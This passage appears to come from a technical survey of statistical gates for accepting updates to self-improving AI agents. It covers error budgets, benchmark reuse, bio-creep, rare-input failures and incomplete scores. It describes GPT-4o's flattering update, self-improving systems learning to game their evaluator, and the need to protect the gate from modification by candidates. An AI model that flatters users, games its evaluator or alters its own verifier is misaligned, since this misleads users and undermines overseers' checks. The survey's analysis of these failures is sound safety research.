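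The gate can explore every combination of states that the three programs can reach together. If p is right and q is wrong on some input, some such input has fewer than 1,000 digits. The gate can therefore decide whether q succeeds wherever p does, for inputs of any length. But programs this simple cannot check whether the parentheses in an arbitrarily long formula match.

A natural restriction for neural networks would be to permit any update that changes each parameter by at most a small amount. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that certifying all such updates together is hard even for networks that only add inputs and multiply them by constants. A polynomial-time method can answer the usual verification questions about one such network with fixed parameters, but when the parameters may vary, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system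 of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, however small the permitted changes are. Checking each updated network separately avoids this difficulty, but the gate must repeat the check for every update.

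## Testing successors on samples

Engineers usually decide whether to install a new version of a program by running both versions on some tasks and comparing the results. Many self-improving AI systems work the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its self-modified coding agents on benchmarks, keeps some in an archive, and discards the rest. It picks agents from the archive to modify next (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). An agent can rewrite its own code but not the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which agents to modify.

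A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a designer usually wants a program that does well on others too. Suppose the designer specifies a probability distribution over tasks and a time limit for each. A gate can then run both programs on tasks drawn at random from this distribution and estimate whether the candidate q has a higher average score than the incumbent p on the whole distribution, including tasks it never drew. The number of tests it needs does not depend on how many possible tasks there are.

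Testing on samples does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the question is easier and the gate may make mistakes. The time limit ensures that every run ends. The gate may accept a candidate that is not better, but the designer chooses a small probability for this error. It may also reject many real improvements, especially small ones. The result about gates that flip coins does not apply, because it covers only gates whose error probability is at most one third on every pair. The diagonal candidate is harmless here, as it is for the bounded score, because it runs out of time while simulating the gate.

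### Spreading an error budget over many attempts

Wu and colleagues use such tests to decide whether to accept each candidate in a long series. In their *paired tests*, both programs attempt the same randomly drawn task. If a program scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the result of a paired test is 1 when only q succeeds, −1 when only p succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The average result over many tasks estimates how much better q is than p.

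The designer chooses a budget δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a candidate that is not better. Each attempt to confirm a candidate then uses up part of this budget:

1. The proposer develops candidates with any data and any method, and selects one.
2. The gate fixes p, q, the score and the sampling rule, and assigns attempt number k an error level α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].
3. It draws new tasks and runs paired tests on them.
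4. It accepts q only if the results pass a statistical test that a candidate no better than p would pass with probability at most α_k. Otherwise p stays in use.

With a budget of 0.05, the levels are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. The first k levels add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds 0.05.

Whatever happened before attempt k, a candidate that is not better passes with probability at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ. The attempts need not be independent, and a proposer may use everything it learned from earlier tests, because the bound at each attempt holds for any earlier history. With a budget of δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted candidate is an improvement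 and the average score never falls.

The budget matters when many candidates are useless. If a gate runs independent tests on 40 candidates that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is about 87%.

A gate that rejects everything also stays within the budget, so the guarantee does not ensure progress. It also holds only if no candidate can alter the gate, its random draws or its record of past attempts, so Wu and colleagues place these parts in a protected layer. Before a system changes its own verifier, it needs a separate argument that the new verifier is valid.

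The gate can also check the results as they arrive and stop early. Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly would raise the error rate, so Wu and colleagues use a test based on betting. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of its current wealth, say half, on q in every paired test. Its wealth grows by half when only q succeeds, falls by half when only p succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If q is not better, these bets make no profit on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the first attempt α is 0.025, so the gate accepts q when the wealth reaches 1/0.025 = 40, which takes at least ten wins.

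### How many tests an improvement needs

Let μ be the true average gain of q over p, and let n be the number of paired tests. According to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, the measured gain exceeds μ by √(2 ln(1/α)/n) or more with probability at most α. A gate that fixes n in advance can therefore accept q whenever the measured gain is larger than this margin. To accept a real improvement with probability at least 1 − β, it needs a second margin, √(2 ln(1/β)/n), in case the measured gain is too low. Both margins fit within μ if

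n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

The table applies this formula to a budget of 0.05 and a 90% chance of accepting the improvement, so β is 0.1:

| Attempt | Error level | Pairs for a 2-point gain | Pairs for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,100 | 236,400 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,100 | 368,400 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 125,600 | 502,500 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tests. Later attempts must meet a stricter error level, but the number of tests depends on the logarithm of that level, so the hundredth attempt needs only about twice as many tests as the first.

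These numbers are always sufficient but often larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible. If p and q differ in outcome on only 10% of tasks, a test that counts just those tasks needs roughly 2,600 pairs to detect a 2-point gain at the first attempt, according to the usual normal approximation.

Testing even a few thousand pairs can take a lot of computing time when each task requires a long run of an AI agent. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts the gate of Wu and colleagues for SEA, an agent that changes its own prompts and working rules but not its language model. Sengupta left this gate out of the live tests on software-engineering tasks because it took too long, so the gains in those tests are not evidence for the gate. In a single run of each comparison on 52 tasks, SEA's other mechanisms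 raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

Sengupta also corrects for updates that might change the tasks the agent later meets. The statistical components come from published results, but nobody has proved that the combination controls errors when the agent produces its own candidates and much of its own data.

### False acceptances and missed improvements

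Wu and colleagues used programs whose true scores they knew, so that they could count mistakes exactly. Each program estimated integrals by dividing the range into a fixed number of intervals, from 8 to 64. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated to within 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each.

One policy screened each candidate on eight randomly drawn tasks and accepted it if it did better than the incumbent. In 76.5% of runs, this policy accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. When candidates also had to pass a confirmation test with up to 1,024 new pairs, this happened in none of the 2,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Confirmation raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7% but required 2,848 paired tests per run instead of 320.

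The error budget itself made no visible difference in this experiment. Confirming every candidate at a fixed 5% level also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer tests. When the integrals had to be accurate to within 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the full procedure with less than a third of the tests.

In a simulation with noisier results, the budget did reduce false acceptances, from 3.4–4.0% of runs to at most 0.2%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When the available gains were small, the system accepted about 0.3 improvements per run with the budget and 1.3 with a fixed 5% level. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 with up to 512 observations, each either 1 or −1. Wu and colleagues calculated that no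 test with the same error level and number of observations could have more than a 14.6% chance of doing so.

They also applied the full procedure to a neural network that classifies images from ImageNet-100, a collection with 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they continued the network's training with three different learning rates and selected the version that did best on development images. They then compared it with the current network in 25,000 paired tests:

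| Attempt | Only candidate correct | Only incumbent correct | Measured gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,941 | 954 | 11.95 points | accept |
| 2 | 401 | 405 | −0.02 points | reject |

The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent on the development images. On a final set of 12,804 images that played no part in either decision, it scored 77.39%, compared with 77.35% for the incumbent. The rejection therefore means only that the tests gave no good reason to install the candidate, not that it was worse. Confirmation took about half a minute per attempt, after roughly four hours of training, because the network classifies images quickly.

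Agents are more expensive to test, and small samples can make a gate reject nearly everything. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents that solve data-science programming problems proposed 288 changes to their *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Only two changes passed validation on 48 tasks. In repeated runs on other tasks, between 26% and 39% of the changes from each of three proposal methods appeared to meet the same target, although these estimates are imprecise. Further runs confirmed that one rejected change raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 points.

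The validation rule of Cai and colleagues separates the tasks the agent now fails from those it completes successfully. Suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks, and the rule allows its performance on the other 60% to change by 5 points on average. In the worst case, the whole change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 3 points. The rule therefore requires repairs on the failed tasks to add more than 3 points to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error.

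Because of this worst-case assumption, the rule cannot accept any change once the agent fails on less than about 4.8% of tasks, even with perfect measurements. Repairing every remaining failure would gain less than the loss the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues remove this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains shrink and become harder to confirm. They prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

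### Reusing the same tests

Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires new random draws at every attempt, but self-improving systems commonly reuse one fixed benchmark. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how this reuse affects reported scores. In every round, each language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the system installed the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. When the set had 16 items, the final score on it exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

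Part of this exaggeration arises in a single round. Suppose four candidates are as good as the incumbent, and the measured gain of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for 16 items. On average, the best of the four will appear to be about 8 points better than the incumbent. Real candidates can be worse than the incumbent, since only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the version they were meant to replace.

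A measured gain can be exaggerated but still partly real. Larger test sets led to larger true gains in classifying questions but not in solving mathematics problems. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than installing whichever version scored highest. Stricter rules may therefore make the reported progress more accurate without making the final program better. To estimate the real gain, Hu and Tang recommend testing the original and current versions on items that the loop never used. With 64 such items, the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate is off by about 6 points.

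A gate can also reuse a test set without losing its guarantee if it reveals very little about the results. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the gate reports to the proposer which candidate it accepted, if any, but no scores. Later candidates can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of past verdicts. Only finitely many sequences are possible before any given round, so the gate can divide its error budget among all the comparisons they could lead to.

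For example, suppose the proposer submits eight candidates per round and the gate has accepted two candidates before round 10. The two acceptances could have happened in 36 pairs of rounds, with eight possible winners each time, so there are 36 × 8 × 8 = 2,304 possible histories. With eight new candidates for each history, the gate has to allow for 18,432 comparisons. Under a total error budget of 0.05, Sun and colleagues give each comparison an error level of about two in a billion. By the sample-size formula above, this level requires only about three times as many tests as the first attempt, again because of the logarithm.

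They compared this method with several others, including one that selects parents in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Up to 20.7% of the changes the other methods accepted were not real improvements, while their own method accepted no false improvements. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best result, so the false acceptances had little effect on the accuracy of the best competing method.

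*PACE* (2026) describes a simpler gate that limits the probability of error in each decision but not over the whole run. In its experiments, one correction for repeated testing was so strict that it sometimes missed the only real improvement.

Each test can also draw a new random sample from a fixed pool, but it then measures accuracy only on that pool. Both attempts in the ImageNet-100 run drew from the same 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues prove that the tests remain valid for accuracy on this pool, even if the proposer has seen earlier results. But a candidate that fits the pool unusually well could pass without being better on any other images.

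### Approved updates that add up to a decline

Tests can also let a system get worse when "better" permits small losses. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examine how the US Food and Drug Administration could let manufacturers update diagnostic software without a new review each time. They measure a program's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one of these and lowers neither by more than 5 points.

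In one simulation, the proposed updates alternately lower sensitivity and specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other measure by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates together lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the gate compared candidates only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Feng and colleagues call this decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. When the gate compared candidates with every version it had approved, both measures stayed at about 0.78. In the earlier example with six tasks, the time limit kept the gate from detecting the losses, whereas this gate can measure every loss but is set to allow it.

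A gate that requires each version to have a higher single average score than the one before avoids this problem, because the last version must then have a higher average than the first. But to combine sensitivity and specificity into one score, the designer has to decide how much specificity to give up for a point of sensitivity.

Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, because a budget that has to last forever eventually requires error levels so small that the gate approves almost nothing. The gate regains part of its budget as old tests drop out of the window, so it can keep approving updates, but the total number of bad approvals can then grow over time. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for their own method. If every attempt uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose results, a system with a lifetime budget will almost surely accept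 only finitely many updates, even if it never runs out of real improvements. Larger tests at later attempts can avoid this limit.

### When conditions change

A sample provides evidence about the distribution it came from. If patients, users or tasks change afterwards, an update that was better may become worse. Feng and colleagues simulated a situation in which the best version changes repeatedly. Their error-controlled gate approved versions that were better only for a while. It ended with a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.63, while a program that never changed ended at 0.77. Averages over the whole period were closer, at about 0.69 for the gate and 0.71 for the unchanged program.

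A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from one distribution throughout. It studies approval rules for data whose distribution changes over time.

The update itself may cause the change, for example if people bring harder problems to an agent that has become more capable. Cai and colleagues give a correction for this, but to use it, a designer needs to know before the update how large the effect could be.

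### Rare inputs

A new version can have a high average score and still fail seriously on rare inputs. Suppose that, on one input in a million, the new version fails where the old one succeeded. A gate that runs 59,100 random tests has a 94% chance of never drawing such an input. Even if it draws one, a single failure barely affects the average.

Lu compared six ways of deciding when a learner can stop consulting its teacher. The learner has to identify a hidden rule that adds up a selection of binary digits, as in the earlier example with three digits, but with 8, 12 or 16 digits. Most inputs come from a limited set of common ones, and a small share come from the full range. Two of the methods stop after a fixed number of questions. The other four work as follows:

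- *Stability:* stop when the learner's predictions on 128 unlabeled inputs have stayed the same for two checks in a row.
- *Statistical test:* stop when the learner answers 252 new random questions without a mistake, with at most eight tries.
- *Complete information from random inputs:* stop when the teacher's answers on the random inputs happen to determine the rule.
- *Chosen questions:* ask about a set of inputs whose answers are certain to determine the rule.

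The number 252 comes from a target of at most 2% wrong answers. A learner that is wrong on more than 2% of inputs has a less than 0.625% chance of answering all 252 questions correctly, so the chance of such a learner passing at least once in eight tries is below 5%.

When 10% of the inputs came from the full range, the stability method stopped using the teacher too early in 32% of trials, leaving a learner that was wrong on more than 2% of inputs. The statistical test never stopped too early, but it used about 1,030 labeled answers on average. Asking chosen questions identified the exact rule every time, using 12 questions on average.

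When only 1% of the inputs came from the full range, the statistical test dismissed the teacher in 91% of the trials, and the error rate averaged about 0.3%. Random inputs determined the complete rule before the learner reached its question limit in only 5% of the trials. A learner with the wrong rule can still be right on all the common inputs here. It is then wrong on half of the inputs from the full range, which is 0.5% of all inputs and well within the 2% target.

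The statistical test is adequate if an occasional mistake is acceptable. If every input matters, the designer needs either a proof or structural information about the rule, as in the chosen questions. A designer who knows which rare situations are dangerous can also test them separately and set a minimum score for each, instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample.

### Scores that leave something out

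A gate can estimate the average score correctly and still accept a worse program if the score omits something important. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a trial with a small group of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results.

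More samples would not have solved this problem. If users prefer flattering answers, a larger trial makes it more certain that they rate the flattering version higher, but it doesn't test whether that version gives good advice. OpenAI needed to use a different measurement or give more weight to the testers' impressions.

Benchmarks can also miss differences between programs. Suppose two AI models are tied on an index of benchmark results, but one does much better on the work a particular company needs. A gate that used this index as its score would rate them about equally, however precisely it measured the index. Testing both models on a sample of the company's own tasks could reveal the difference, which could be smaller or larger at another company.

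The problem can get worse during self-improvement. A system that learns from an evaluator's verdicts may learn to produce whatever the evaluator rewards, and this will then look like progress in further tests by the same evaluator.
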